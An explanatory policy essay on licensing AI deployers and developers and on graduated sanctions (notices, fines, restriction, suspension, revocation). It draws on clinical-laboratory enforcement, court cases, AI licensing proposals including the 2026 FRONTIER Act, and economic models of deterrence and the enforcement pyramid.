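# Revocable Operating Licenses and Graduated Sanctions for Deployed AI Systems

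## What an operating license is and how graduated sanctions work

An operating license is official permission to run a system or service under set conditions. The regulator that grants it can restrict, suspend or revoke it if the holder breaks the conditions or the activity proves unsafe. Governments license nuclear plants, clinical laboratories, doctors and racehorse trainers in this way. The practice is old. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) cites England's Ale Houses Act of 1552, which required licenses for pubs to control disorder. Several proposals would extend licensing to companies that run AI systems. Licensing regimes commonly include graduated sanctions, which are responses that become more severe as violations grow more serious or recur.

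### How a license differs from other controls

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a regulatory permit as permission that an agency grants at its discretion, under a statute and subject to court review, to do something the statute would otherwise prohibit. Here, "permit" and "license" mean the same thing. The US Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the ground rules for federal agencies, uses "license" more loosely to include registrations, certificates, charters and memberships. The name of the permission therefore matters less than whether operating without it is unlawful and whether the regulator can take it away from one particular holder.

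Plain registration usually fails that test, because the operator just gives the regulator its name and details and continues operating. Registration starts to become licensing when the regulator can refuse or remove an entry. Biber and Ruhl describe a halfway form, the notice of intent, in which an operator tells the agency what it plans to do and may proceed unless the agency acts to stop it. They also distinguish general permits, which allow a whole category of activity until the agency withdraws approval, from specific permits, which leave each applicant's activity prohibited until the agency approves it. They recommend general permits where the risk of harm is low and varies little from case to case, and specific permits where both the risk and its variation are high. The choice affects sanctions because an agency that issues a general permit with no duty to report has no list of the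 people using it, and so does not know which users to sanction.

Product certification applies to a product, not to the person using it. The FCC oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves, but it also certifies devices that emit radio signals, including the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo. The toy had to meet the FCC's criteria, but a child could play with it without a license. The European Union's AI Act also uses the vocabulary of product certification. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements, and the CE marking as the provider's sign that it does. The Act's remedies also apply to the product. A withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a recall can go as far as disabling a system that customers already use. A recall can therefore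 stop a service as completely as suspending a license would, but it depends on the state of the product, so careful operators lose the product along with careless ones.

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, the RAND policy analyst Smith (2024) contrasts licensing with liability, under which courts award damages only after someone has suffered harm. A company that pays the damages may go on operating as before. With a one-time approval, the regulator examines the system before release but has little control over it afterward. Smith thinks many AI models will likely show new capabilities and faults after passing their evaluations, and suggests license conditions that continue after deployment, such as monitoring a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous behavior and reporting the findings.

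### Developers and deployers

A developer builds or trains an AI system, and a deployer puts it to use and runs it. The EU AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. It calls the developer a "provider" and defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

A robotaxi company that writes its own driving software and runs its own cars is both developer and deployer. If a regulator suspends its permit, the company that loses the fares also employs the engineers who can find the fault. When a hospital buys a model for reading chest scans, the hospital is the deployer and the vendor is the developer. The hospital can switch the model off, have a radiologist check every result, or stop using it on patients it was never meant for, but it probably cannot retrain the model. Suspending the hospital's license would protect that hospital's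 patients while the vendor's other customers went on using the same model, and the sanction would affect the vendor only through lost sales or an angry client. A hospital can also misuse a sound model by ignoring its instructions, and then a sanction on the vendor would miss the party at fault. Smith suggests that different companies could hold different licenses, one for the data center, one for training and one for deployment.

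### The usual sequence of sanctions

American clinical laboratories, for example, hold certificates that work much like operating licenses, and they often run instruments that other companies built. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates them, has three lighter sanctions under *Subpart R--Enforcement Procedures* (a directed plan of correction, onsite monitoring by the state, and a fine) and three heavier ones (limitation, suspension, and revocation of the certificate). It can impose the lighter sanctions instead of the heavier ones or in addition to them, and it does not have to start with the lightest. HHS, the US health department, confirmed in a 2022 decision that a single "condition-level" deficiency, meaning a failure to meet one of the basic conditions for certification, is enough to justify any of the six. The sequence below is ordered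 by severity, but a regulator that needs to act quickly can skip steps.

Suspending or revoking a license normally begins with a notice. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the agency must first tell the license holder in writing which facts or conduct may warrant the action, and give the holder a chance to show or achieve compliance. The exceptions are willful violations and cases where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extends the same protection to changes in a license's terms. ATF's *Opportunity for compliance* gives holders of federal explosives licenses 15 days to reply with facts, arguments or proposals. At this stage the operator pays for lawyers and staff time, and its reputation suffers somewhat if the notice becomes public.

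The cost of a corrective plan is the cost of the repair, which for an AI deployer might mean adding a human check, narrowing the system's use or retraining the model. The regulator must identify a specific deficiency and, if it dictates the plan itself, must also know how to fix it. Knowing how to fix an AI system is hard for a regulator. Smith wrote in 2024 that industry and universities had machine learning expertise that the federal government lacked.

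Under closer monitoring, the operator must let inspectors onto its premises or let the regulator read its logs. CMS needs no more proof to impose monitoring than to require a plan, though somebody has to supply the inspectors. Monitoring also makes the regulator more likely to find the next violation.

Before yearly inflation adjustments, eCFR's *Civil money penalty* sets fines for laboratories at $50 to $3,000 per day or per violation for an ordinary condition-level deficiency, and $3,050 to $10,000 for one that poses "immediate jeopardy", the rules' term for the most urgent danger. CMS can fine a laboratory only for a deficiency it has found, and it weighs the deficiency's severity and duration, the laboratory's intent and compliance history, whether the same deficiency appeared in three consecutive inspections, and how accurate and available the laboratory's records are. Fines begin to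 accrue 5 days after notice in jeopardy cases and 15 days after notice in others. They stop when CMS verifies compliance or takes the heavier step of limiting, suspending or revoking the certificate. If a laboratory removes the jeopardy but not the deficiency, its fine drops to the lower range. The laboratory has 60 days to request a hearing, and CMS may reduce the fine by 35 percent if the laboratory does not request one. At the top daily rate, a fine reaches $300,000 over 30 days, which is a tiny amount for a company with revenue in the billions.

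A restriction removes part of what the license allows. A laboratory may lose permission to run some of its tests. Under California's 2026 permit rules, a robotaxi operator may lose permission to operate in a district, at certain speeds or with part of its fleet. The operator loses the income from the restricted activity but keeps the rest. A regulator needs more evidence to choose a sensible restriction than to stop all operations, because it has to know which part of the operation is dangerous.

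Suspension temporarily stops all income while rent and wages continue, and the losses can continue after it ends. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a harness-racing trainer suspended for 15 days, Justice Brennan's concurrence explains that a suspended trainer misses races he cannot run later, and that the horses' owners move to another trainer at once and often stay there. A hospital that replaces a suspended diagnostic service might not return to it either. To suspend a license, the regulator must show grounds listed in the statute and offer a hearing, though in an emergency the hearing can follow the suspension.

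Revocation ends the right to operate and can also restrict the people involved. In the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Vitas Laboratory, LLC* (2022), the judge revoked a laboratory's certificate, and the law then barred its owner and operators from owning, operating or directing any such laboratory for two years. Without this bar, an owner could reopen under another name. A laboratory has a right to a hearing before an administrative law judge, where CMS must defend its findings.

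### Four jobs a sanction can do

Specific deterrence is a sanction's effect on the later conduct of the party that received it. General deterrence is its effect on everyone else under the same regulator. Incapacitation prevents harm by taking away the ability to operate, whether or not anyone is deterred. The remaining function of a sanction is forcing repair, which means getting the operator to fix what went wrong.

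A sanction can serve one of these aims without serving the others. A confidential corrective plan may produce an excellent repair but deter no other operators, because they never hear of it. A large, public fine may deter a whole industry while leaving the faulty system running. Revocation incapacitates completely and is likely to deter competitors, but a company that has lost its license for good has no further reason to repair the system or help anyone else understand the failure. Suspension with conditions for return combines incapacitation with a strong incentive to repair. That incentive is weaker when the license holder cannot make the repair, as with the hospital that bought its model. Deterrence also requires an operator that could have acted differently. Sanctions cannot deter a deployer that did not know about a fault and could not have found it with reasonable care, though its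 system may still need to be stopped.

Severe penalties for minor first violations also weaken marginal deterrence, the extra penalty for a worse or further violation that gives an offender a reason to stop at the lesser one. If a minor first breach leads to revocation, an operator that has committed one loses nothing more by committing a second or concealing the first. The operator also has little reason to self-report, which means disclosing its own violations or failures to the regulator. This problem is one reason to grade sanctions and a basis for the enforcement pyramid of Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in which regulators start with persuasion and escalate toward revocation only when persuasion fails.

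### Emergency suspension, hearings and reinstatement

*Barry v. Barchi* shows what American law requires when a failure is too urgent for a notice period. In June 1976 a urine test found a drug in a horse that John Barchi had trained, and New York's racing authorities suspended his license for 15 days without a formal hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the license was his property for constitutional purposes, because state law allowed suspension only on proof of certain kinds of fault. (A statute that let an AI regulator revoke at will would give license holders a weaker claim.) The state could suspend him before a hearing if it had probable cause, and the word of its testing official was enough for that. But it owed him a prompt hearing afterwards, which New York's statute didn't guarantee. The statute set no date for the hearing and gave the board up to 30 days after it to decide,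 so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone tested the evidence.

The justices disagreed about the significance of the 16 days that passed between the finding and the suspension. The majority counted the delay in the state's favor because Barchi had used the time to give investigators his side. Brennan thought that a regulator able to wait 16 days could hardly claim urgency. New York has since written the urgency requirement into its general law. An agency must find that public health, safety or welfare "imperatively requires emergency action" and must put that finding in the order. A state court threw out the suspension of a racetrack veterinarian because the board had made no such finding.

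Requiring a hearing before suspension can encourage licensees to withhold evidence. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that suspended the licenses of drivers who refused a breath test. The Court reasoned that a prior hearing would encourage drivers to refuse the test and then demand the hearing to delay the suspension. An AI deployer that could keep its system running until a hearing ended would have a similar motive to withhold its logs.

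The laboratory rules allow quick sanctions in emergencies. According to CustomsMobile's *Action when deficiencies pose immediate jeopardy*, the laboratory must act at once, and if a revisit finds that the jeopardy remains, CMS suspends or limits the certificate no earlier than five days after notice. In the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Center Clinical Laboratory* (1995), the agency found that a New Jersey laboratory failed seven conditions on May 27, 1993, and suspended it from June 1, the date by which the agency had requested an acceptable plan of correction. The agency received no acceptable plan and revoked the certificate effective June 25.

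The effect of a suspension depends largely on how it ends. Barchi's had a fixed length and would have expired even if he hadn't guarded his horses any better. A suspension that ends on proof of repair gives the operator a reason to fix the problem quickly, and it puts the burden of proof on the party that knows the system best. Proving repair is more complicated for AI because a retrained model is in part a new one, and tests of the old version provide little evidence about faults the retraining may have introduced. A cautious regulator would test the new version and bring it back in stages, starting with a small fleet or a single ward. A revoked license can't be reinstated, so the former holder has to apply again after any bar on reapplying has expired.

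### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models predict what an operator would do if it weighed the gains from a violation against the chance and size of the penalty. They can show that a sequence of sanctions defeats its own purpose under stated assumptions, but not whether real companies meet those assumptions. Experiments can vary one thing at a time, such as the frequency of inspections while the fine stays constant, which separates causes that change together in practice. However, the stakes in experiments are usually small, and experimenters cannot take away a participant's business.

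Enforcement records cover real licensees with real money at risk. However, regulators tend to target the worst operators, who might have improved anyway. A drop in recorded violations can also mean either that operators have become safer or that they have become better at hiding violations. Records of harm collected by someone other than the operator, such as hospital admissions or police crash reports, are harder to distort. Case reports are the main source of evidence on AI itself. They can establish who knew what and when, and how long a service stayed off the road, but a single case can't show what would have happened under a different sanction.

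## Proposals to license AI and the case against them

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license AI efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licenses away, according to Brookings. Within four months, senators had proposed two licensing schemes, neither of which became law. Most proposals since then would license the companies that build the largest models. Few would cover the hospitals, banks or taxi companies that use AI models, although several of the arguments for licensing are strongest for these users.

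### Who would need a license, and how they could lose it

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for licensing AI companies in September 2023. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. License holders would have to register information about their models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Companies that only deploy AI in high-risk settings would not need a license, but they would have to tell people when AI was making a decision about them and let them ask for a human review. The framework sets no terms for revoking a license, so it is hard to say how much it would deter violations.

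Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham's Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act would require "dominant platforms" with enough monthly users and annual sales to hold a license to operate, according to Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*. The definition covers social media and online shops as well as AI tools. Each year, the company's chief executive, finance chief and information chief would jointly certify that it complied with the act. The licensing office could revoke a license for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that had caused harm, if the company had done nothing to address it. A single disastrous violation would not be enough, nor would a long series of violations that the company was visibly trying to fix.

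*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposes requiring a company to have a license to release a frontier model widely. A frontier model here is a highly capable general-purpose model that could have dangerous abilities. The paper calls the license holder a deployer, meaning the developer that releases the model, not a hospital that buys it. The company would keep its license for as long as it could show that it met a set of safety standards. The group would also consider a separate license for development, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use unreleased models internally. The lighter sanctions they propose are public naming and fines. They would consider it justified to shut a company out of the market if, for example, it repeatedly released models useful to cybercriminals,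 caused billions of dollars in damage and ignored explicit instructions from the regulator.

*Certified Safe* (2024) bases its scheme on the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying aircraft types. A developer would need authorization before training a large model. During training, the regulator would list requirements and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. In aviation, an airline also needs its own certificate to carry passengers, however sound its aircraft are, and AI proposals have mostly not copied this second layer.

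*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the advocacy group ControlAI, comes a little closer to that second layer. It proposes a training license for models that take more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a compute license for data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, and an application license for anyone building a product on a licensed model. The application license would name the product's purpose and sector. A hospital would apparently need one to build its own triage tool on a licensed model, but might not need one to use a finished tool it bought. A board of experts could order the shutdown of dangerous models or applications, but ControlAI describes no milder sanction.

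Today a company can usually run an AI system until someone proves that it broke the law. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue for reversing this default for high-risk AI, which would be unlawful until its developer showed that it was accurate, fair, free of manipulation and legitimate in its purposes.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), written by a single engineer, is the proposal that looks most like an operating license for deployers. It proposes a digital certificate for one system in one use and one jurisdiction. The certificate covers the model, its data, the actions it can take, human oversight, shutdown controls and intended use. An assessor scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and professional norms, effects on third parties, control and auditability. Every score must reach a threshold set by the jurisdiction,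 so high accuracy cannot make up for missing shutdown controls. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, but the formula makes sense only if a higher score means less risk. The authority can attach conditions, such as a mandatory human veto. It can suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, if the evidence turns out to be false, or if the system changes beyond its approved scope. It can also do so if regulators raise the threshold, even when the operator has done nothing wrong.

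### The bills of 2026

House members have since proposed licensing the outside bodies that check AI developers' safety work. Their discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released on June 4, 2026, would require these "independent verification organisations" to hold an operating license (Digital Policy Alert, *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation*, 2026). In July, part of the draft became a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

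Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a "large frontier developer" could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of its names, addresses, owners and contacts, and paying a fee. The term covers companies that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. This requirement is registration rather than an operating license, because the bill gives the Commerce Department no grounds for rejecting a truthful and complete statement.

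A separate power in the bill is much closer to suspension. The Secretary of Commerce could stop or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover as little as one purpose or one group of users, and it must state the criteria for lifting it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and a developer that asks for a hearing must get a decision within 30 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator can go to prison for 10 years. But the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage,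 so the power would not cover a diagnostic model that missed one cancer a week.

The bill would license only the verifiers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a verifier, which would report to the government at least every six months. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the license of a verifier that loses its independence, departs seriously from its approved plan or relies on obsolete methods. It would also have to revoke the license if a model the verifier checked proves inadequately safe, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The threat of revocation matters more because the bill would shield licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

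The bill would stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk audits, registrations or approvals on developers, but would mostly leave states free to regulate how deployers use AI. State rules for deployers could not place substantive duties on developers over how they build, test or release models. A state could probably license hospitals that use diagnostic AI, but probably not if the license required the vendor to retrain its model.

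### The case for licensing deployers

A deployer controls how a model is used, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a hospital is using it for triage. Saparning argues that regulation should apply to deployments because that is where legal harm occurs, and that tort law already focuses on how people use a tool. He overstates the point in concluding that safety work on models will always fail, since a hospital's supervision cannot make up for every defect in a product it bought. Still, licensing the deployer lets a regulator control the circumstances of use directly, whereas licensing the developer affects them only indirectly.

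Licensing also lets a regulator suspend a company's license, a sanction the company cannot treat as a running cost. The FRONTIER Act would fine a large developer $10,000 a day for operating without a current registration. The Act covers only companies that have spent an average of more than $900,000 a day on AI, so the fine would add about 1 percent to a company's AI spending at that threshold. The Act's heavier fines, of up to $1 million a day, would take about a fifth of the revenue of the smallest company in its top tier, but less than 1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year. A suspension does not have to be scaled to the company's size, because the operator loses whatever the activity was earning. Suspension is also awkward to use because it stops the activity. When the operator is a hospital, patients may lose a service they depend on, and an operator that knows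 this may doubt that the regulator will go through with it.

A licensing authority can also act before anyone proves harm in court, which Smith identifies as its advantage over liability. A patient who sues over a missed diagnosis has to show that the model caused the injury, and may need the hospital's own records to do so. A regulator could suspend the hospital's permission to use the model because those records were missing, just as CMS can act against a laboratory that fails a condition without finding an injured patient. This works only if the conditions predict harm well; otherwise the regulator will stop safe systems for paperwork failures.

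### Objections and replies

Critics worry that licensing will keep small companies out. An application costs roughly the same to prepare whether the applicant has ten employees or ten thousand, and Anderljung and colleagues accept that governments might need to subsidize smaller firms. Warren and Graham would instead license only the largest companies. Lenhart notes that many supporters of licensing would rather select by risk, covering tools for hiring or facial recognition whoever makes them, even though critics can then object that licensing keeps new entrants out. For deployers, risk seems the better test. A small clinic can do serious harm with a bad diagnostic model, while a huge retailer that uses AI to write product descriptions probably can't. ControlAI would lower the cost of applying by automatically approving applications that closely resemble ones already licensed, and the general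 permits that Biber and Ruhl recommend for low-risk activities would also lower it.

Government's lack of expertise is a harder objection to answer. Regulators who know less than the industry depend on it for information, which Anderljung and colleagues connect to weak enforcement and regulatory capture. Smith suggests using contractors and partnerships at first, but thinks the agency will eventually need its own machine learning and cybersecurity staff. The FRONTIER Act would hand much of the technical work to verifiers, but the Commerce Department would still have to judge whether a verifier's methods were adequate before licensing it. Deployer licensing has an advantage here because existing agencies already understand many of the settings where AI is used. A health regulator understands the consequences of a missed cancer and can compare a hospital's error rates before and after it adopts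 a model, without knowing how the model works. It would have more trouble judging whether a proposed repair to the model was sound.

The Brookings commentary is mainly about regulatory capture. Its author, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, writes that broadcast licenses began with expectations of diversity, competition and fairness, but the industry gradually got these weakened or removed, and the licenses came to protect the holders' businesses. His experience deserves weight, but spectrum is scarce, and one station's license keeps others off its frequency. A regulator could license every hospital that met its standards without taking anything from existing holders. Incumbents could still lobby for standards that only they could meet, so the Blumenthal-Hawley framework calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest waiting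 periods before regulators take industry jobs. Records from professional licensing boards, discussed later, give some idea of how often such precautions are needed. Saparning counts "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents" among the strategic advantages of his certificates, although these are close to what critics of licensing fear.

Anyone can download an open model and run it without permission. The former FCC chairman compares this with pirate radio, recalling an illegal station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a transmitter. His analogy may understate the difficulty, since a radio station reveals its location by broadcasting and a private copy of a model does not. ControlAI's compute license would not help much, because running a small downloaded model takes far less computing power than the license's threshold. The license would catch large training runs well before they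 finished, since a data center exactly at the threshold would need more than three years of continuous work to reach the threshold for a training license. Even an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not reach a stranger who already had a copy.

This objection is much stronger against licensing models than against licensing deployers. A hospital has an address, insurance and a reputation, and a robotaxi fleet is visible on the street. Regulators can forbid such deployers to use a model even if they can't control every copy of it. Deployer licensing does little about a fraudster working from home, who would never apply for a license, but criminal law would have to deal with that person in any case.

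The last objection is that licensing may be the wrong tool. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, argues that regulators often target AI when they could control the harm better elsewhere. For example, if libraries and search engines offer much the same information about biological weapons as a chatbot, licensing the chatbot may do less than controlling the laboratories and materials needed to make the weapons. Guha and colleagues wrote when models were much weaker, so their judgment about chatbots may no longer hold, but regulators still need to compare the places where they could control a harm. They also point out that safety tests work best when they imitate real use, as car crash tests do, and that nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when it is released. Regulators would also have to decide when an update is big enough to need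 a new license.

Licensing a particular deployment largely answers the objection about unknown uses, because a regulator can test a triage model on the kind of patients the hospital treats. Updates remain a problem, and may be a worse one for deployers, because a vendor can change a model for hundreds of hospitals overnight. Requiring every hospital to reapply after an update would give them a reason to delay updates that fix faults, but if none had to reapply, the regulator would be relying on outdated tests.

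### Liability, registration, disclosure and audits

Critics of licensing generally want some other form of control. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that competition among chatbots, and between chatbots and other information sources, can correct much of the misinformation and bias in chatbots' answers, and that licensing would damage this competition. He prefers transparency, traceability and audits. His argument is reasonable for a person who can check one chatbot's answer against another's, but such competition does not help a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi or a patient who doesn't know which model read the scan.

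Zhang would have courts apply the Hand formula when a chatbot causes tangible harm. In its basic form, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose cost (B) was less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Zhang favors the marginal version, which compares the cost of a little more care with the expected harm it would prevent. An advantage over a license condition is that a regulator doesn't have to choose the precaution in advance. But the threat of damages produces the right amount of care only if injured people discover what caused their injuries and sue successfully, and the company can pay. Saparning would add insurance, with insurers refusing to cover uncertified systems. That could put earlier pressure on hospitals that need coverage, but less on a company rich enough to bear its own losses. Licensing and liability can also be combined, as in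 the Blumenthal-Hawley framework.

Registration is cheaper than licensing. Guha and colleagues explain that without registration, an agency receiving reports of harm may not know which system they concern, or whether several reports concern the same system. They cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after registration requirements took effect. They warn, however, that heavy registration duties could discourage the researchers who supply much of the public's knowledge about large models. Registration would probably help any licensing scheme, but by itself it does nothing to a registered operator that ignores a known fault.

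Audits produce better information than registration if the auditor is independent. Saparning objects that vendors commission the audits, that methods differ and that a bad result does not stop anyone from deploying the system. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this by forbidding large developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the findings and by requiring them to publish summaries. A company might then lose customers over a bad audit, although patients rarely choose a hospital by its software. An audit can force a repair only if somebody is able to act on the findings.

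Brookings proposes a broader alternative in which a specialized agency enforces standards for everyone, without licenses. If that agency can order companies to stop, the proposal differs little from licensing in practice. The main remaining difference is who has to act after a company is stopped. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order expires unless the government proves its case again every 90 days, which protects companies from a careless or political regulator. A license suspension can last until the operator proves that it has fixed the problem, which protects the public from a slow regulator.

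### Which disputes evidence could settle

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as whether AI should be lawful until somebody objects or, as Malgieri and Pasquale propose, unlawful until somebody approves it. Enforcement records cannot settle that question. Other questions are factual but need different evidence. To learn whether licensing keeps out small companies, researchers would have to count the companies entering the market before and after licensing began. The reach of downloaded models depends on who runs them and for what purpose.

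One of the main arguments for licensing is that losing permission to operate changes conduct when fines do not. Evidence on sanctions can test this. If licensed facilities and professionals reoffend as often after a suspension as after a fine, the argument fails, though suspension would still prevent harm while it lasted. Enforcement records can also show whether regulators suspend or revoke the licenses of operators that the public depends on, and whether agencies with little technical knowledge choose restrictions that remove the danger.

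The proposals rest on opposite assumptions about how the risk of revocation affects reporting, which is another factual question. An operator could lose Saparning's certificate after any serious incident, so it has a reason to describe its incidents as minor. The FRONTIER Act lets a verifier keep its license if it reported the weakness in time. No proposal offers the same protection to a deployer that reports its own failures.

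## What formal models say about escalating penalties and self-reporting

In the standard economic model of law enforcement, an operator compares its gain from breaking a rule, *g*, with its expected loss. The expected loss is *p* × *s*, where *p* is the probability that the regulator detects the violation and *s* is the cost of the sanction to the operator. An operator that cares only about money complies when *p* × *s* is at least *g*. If a hospital could save $1 million by dropping the radiologist who checks its diagnostic model's results, and the regulator has a 20 percent chance of finding out, the sanction must cost the hospital at least $5 million. *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968) built a theory of public policy on this comparison, in which the government chooses how much to spend on catching offenders and how to punish them.

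The cheapest way to deter violations in this model is to inspect rarely and punish heavily. Inspectors cost money, whereas a fine only moves money from the operator to the government. If a regulator halves the chance of detection and doubles the fine, the expected fine, *p* × *s*, stays the same and the regulator spends less. It can repeat this step until the fine equals everything the offender owns. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) sets out this argument and several reasons why it fails. A licensing regulator that followed it would inspect very few AI deployers and revoke the license of any it found in violation.

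### Why revocation cannot be the penalty for everything

A sanction can't take more than an operator has to lose. If a start-up with $3 million in assets, rather than the hospital, ran the diagnostic service, a 20 percent chance of losing everything would cost it $600,000 on average, which is less than the $1 million it would save. Revocation is limited in a similar way because it takes away the future profit from the licensed activity, so a company that already plans to close a failing product has almost nothing at stake. Companies can also deliberately reduce what they could lose by moving assets to a related firm. Once the sanction is as high as it can go, the regulator has to detect more violations or find someone with more money to hold responsible. Polinsky and Shavell recommend holding the hiring firm responsible when an employee or contractor can't pay, because the firm usually can.

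Heavy penalties for small violations also remove marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a lesser violation instead of a worse one. Polinsky and Shavell credit the term to Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), first published in 1970. Imagine a robotaxi company that could save $6 million by skipping sensor checks or $8 million by running cars with a known braking fault. The regulator detects either violation a quarter of the time and revokes a license worth $20 million, so each carries an expected penalty of $5 million. Skipping the checks would net the company $1 million and running the faulty cars would net $3 million, so it runs the faulty cars. If the penalty for skipping checks were only $8 million, the expected penalty would fall to $2 million, and skipping checks would become the more profitable choice. But another company that could save $4 million by skipping checks,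 and would have complied under the threat of revocation, would now skip them too.

Licensing regulators usually can't avoid this trade-off by looking for small violations less often and punishing them more, because the same visit can reveal a missing logbook or a dangerous fault. They have to visit often enough to catch the dangerous faults, and at that rate a moderate fine is enough to deter missing logbooks. Polinsky and Shavell show that when one inspection can reveal many kinds of violation, the best penalties rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for the most harmful violations.

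Deterrence weakens both when inspectors clear violators and when they penalize operators that complied. Suppose that inspectors clear 20 percent of the violators they examine and wrongly find a violation at 10 percent of the compliant operators. In Polinsky and Shavell's formula, violating then adds only *p* × *s* × (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) to an operator's expected penalty, instead of *p* × *s*. The hospital's sanction would have to rise from $5 million to about $7.1 million to have the same effect, and a hospital that complied would still lose about $140,000 on average. If operators dislike risk, the harm of exposing many innocent ones to a ruinous penalty can outweigh the savings on inspections. Some would take wasteful precautions, such as having two radiologists read every scan, and others would give up a useful system. Even a careful regulator will make both kinds of error if it judges an AI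 model from a sample of its decisions.

The threat also has to be believable. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, observes that many agencies have no effective power except to suspend or withdraw a license, and that taking a television station off the air is too drastic for all but the most extraordinary offenses. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, give the example of revoking a major utility's license. An operator facing such a threat also multiplies the sanction by the chance that the regulator will carry it out. If losing its license would cost the hospital $50 million but it sees only a 2 percent chance that the regulator would close a service patients need, its expected loss is $1 million after detection and $200,000 before it. A $6 million fine that the regulator would certainly impose carries an expected loss of $1.2 million before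 detection, which is enough to persuade the hospital to keep the radiologist.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* describes an enforcement pyramid that is widest at the bottom because regulators do most of their work there, by persuasion. The higher levels are a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension and finally revocation. How far the regulator climbs depends on how the operator responds. If an operator fixes the problem after the warning letter, the regulator does not fine it and goes back to treating it as cooperative.

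John Scholz modeled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better in any one round by taking advantage of the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. Suppose that complying costs a firm 4 a year under a cooperative regulator and 10 under a strict one that insists on every formality, while evading costs nothing under the cooperative regulator and 8 under the strict one. The firm saves money in any single year by evading, whatever the regulator does. A regulator that expects this will be strict from the start, so the firm pays 8 a year instead of the 4 it would pay if both sides cooperated.

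Tit-for-tat can get the regulator and the firm out of this trap if they meet repeatedly. The regulator cooperates in the first year, and after that it cooperates if the firm complied the year before and is strict if the firm evaded. A firm that evades once and then complies pays nothing in the first year and 10 in the second, compared with a total of 8 if it had complied in both. A firm that evades every year pays nothing in the first year and 8 a year after that, which leaves it worse off than a firm that always complies from the third year on. Forgiveness matters as much as retaliation, because a firm that expected strict treatment forever would have no reason to return to compliance. The strategy is weak at the end of the relationship, because a firm that is about to leave the business can evade in its final year at no cost.

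Braithwaite reaches the same strategy from nearly opposite assumptions about motives. He thinks that most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, and that executives have both a profit-maximizing and a law-abiding side. He argues that persuasion alone encourages the profit-maximizing side to cheat, while constant punishment alienates the law-abiding side and teaches whole industries to resist. Punishment also uses up resources, and he writes that a highly punitive mine inspectorate spends more time in court than in mines. He also makes an argument that seems especially relevant to AI, which is that regulators have to rely more on persuasion when technology changes faster than they can write detailed rules, because the rules they could punish companies for breaking are out of date.

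The theory claims that a severe last resort makes persuasion work, even if the regulator almost never uses it. The intermediate steps reconcile this with the point about television stations, because each refusal makes the next step easier to defend to politicians and courts. Suppose the regulator has an 80 percent chance of taking each next step against an operator that keeps refusing. Five steps separate persuasion from revocation, so an operator that refuses every time has about a one-in-three chance of losing its license. The same regulator might have almost no chance of revoking a license for a first offense. Without the middle steps, it would have only persuasion and a penalty it can't bring itself to impose.

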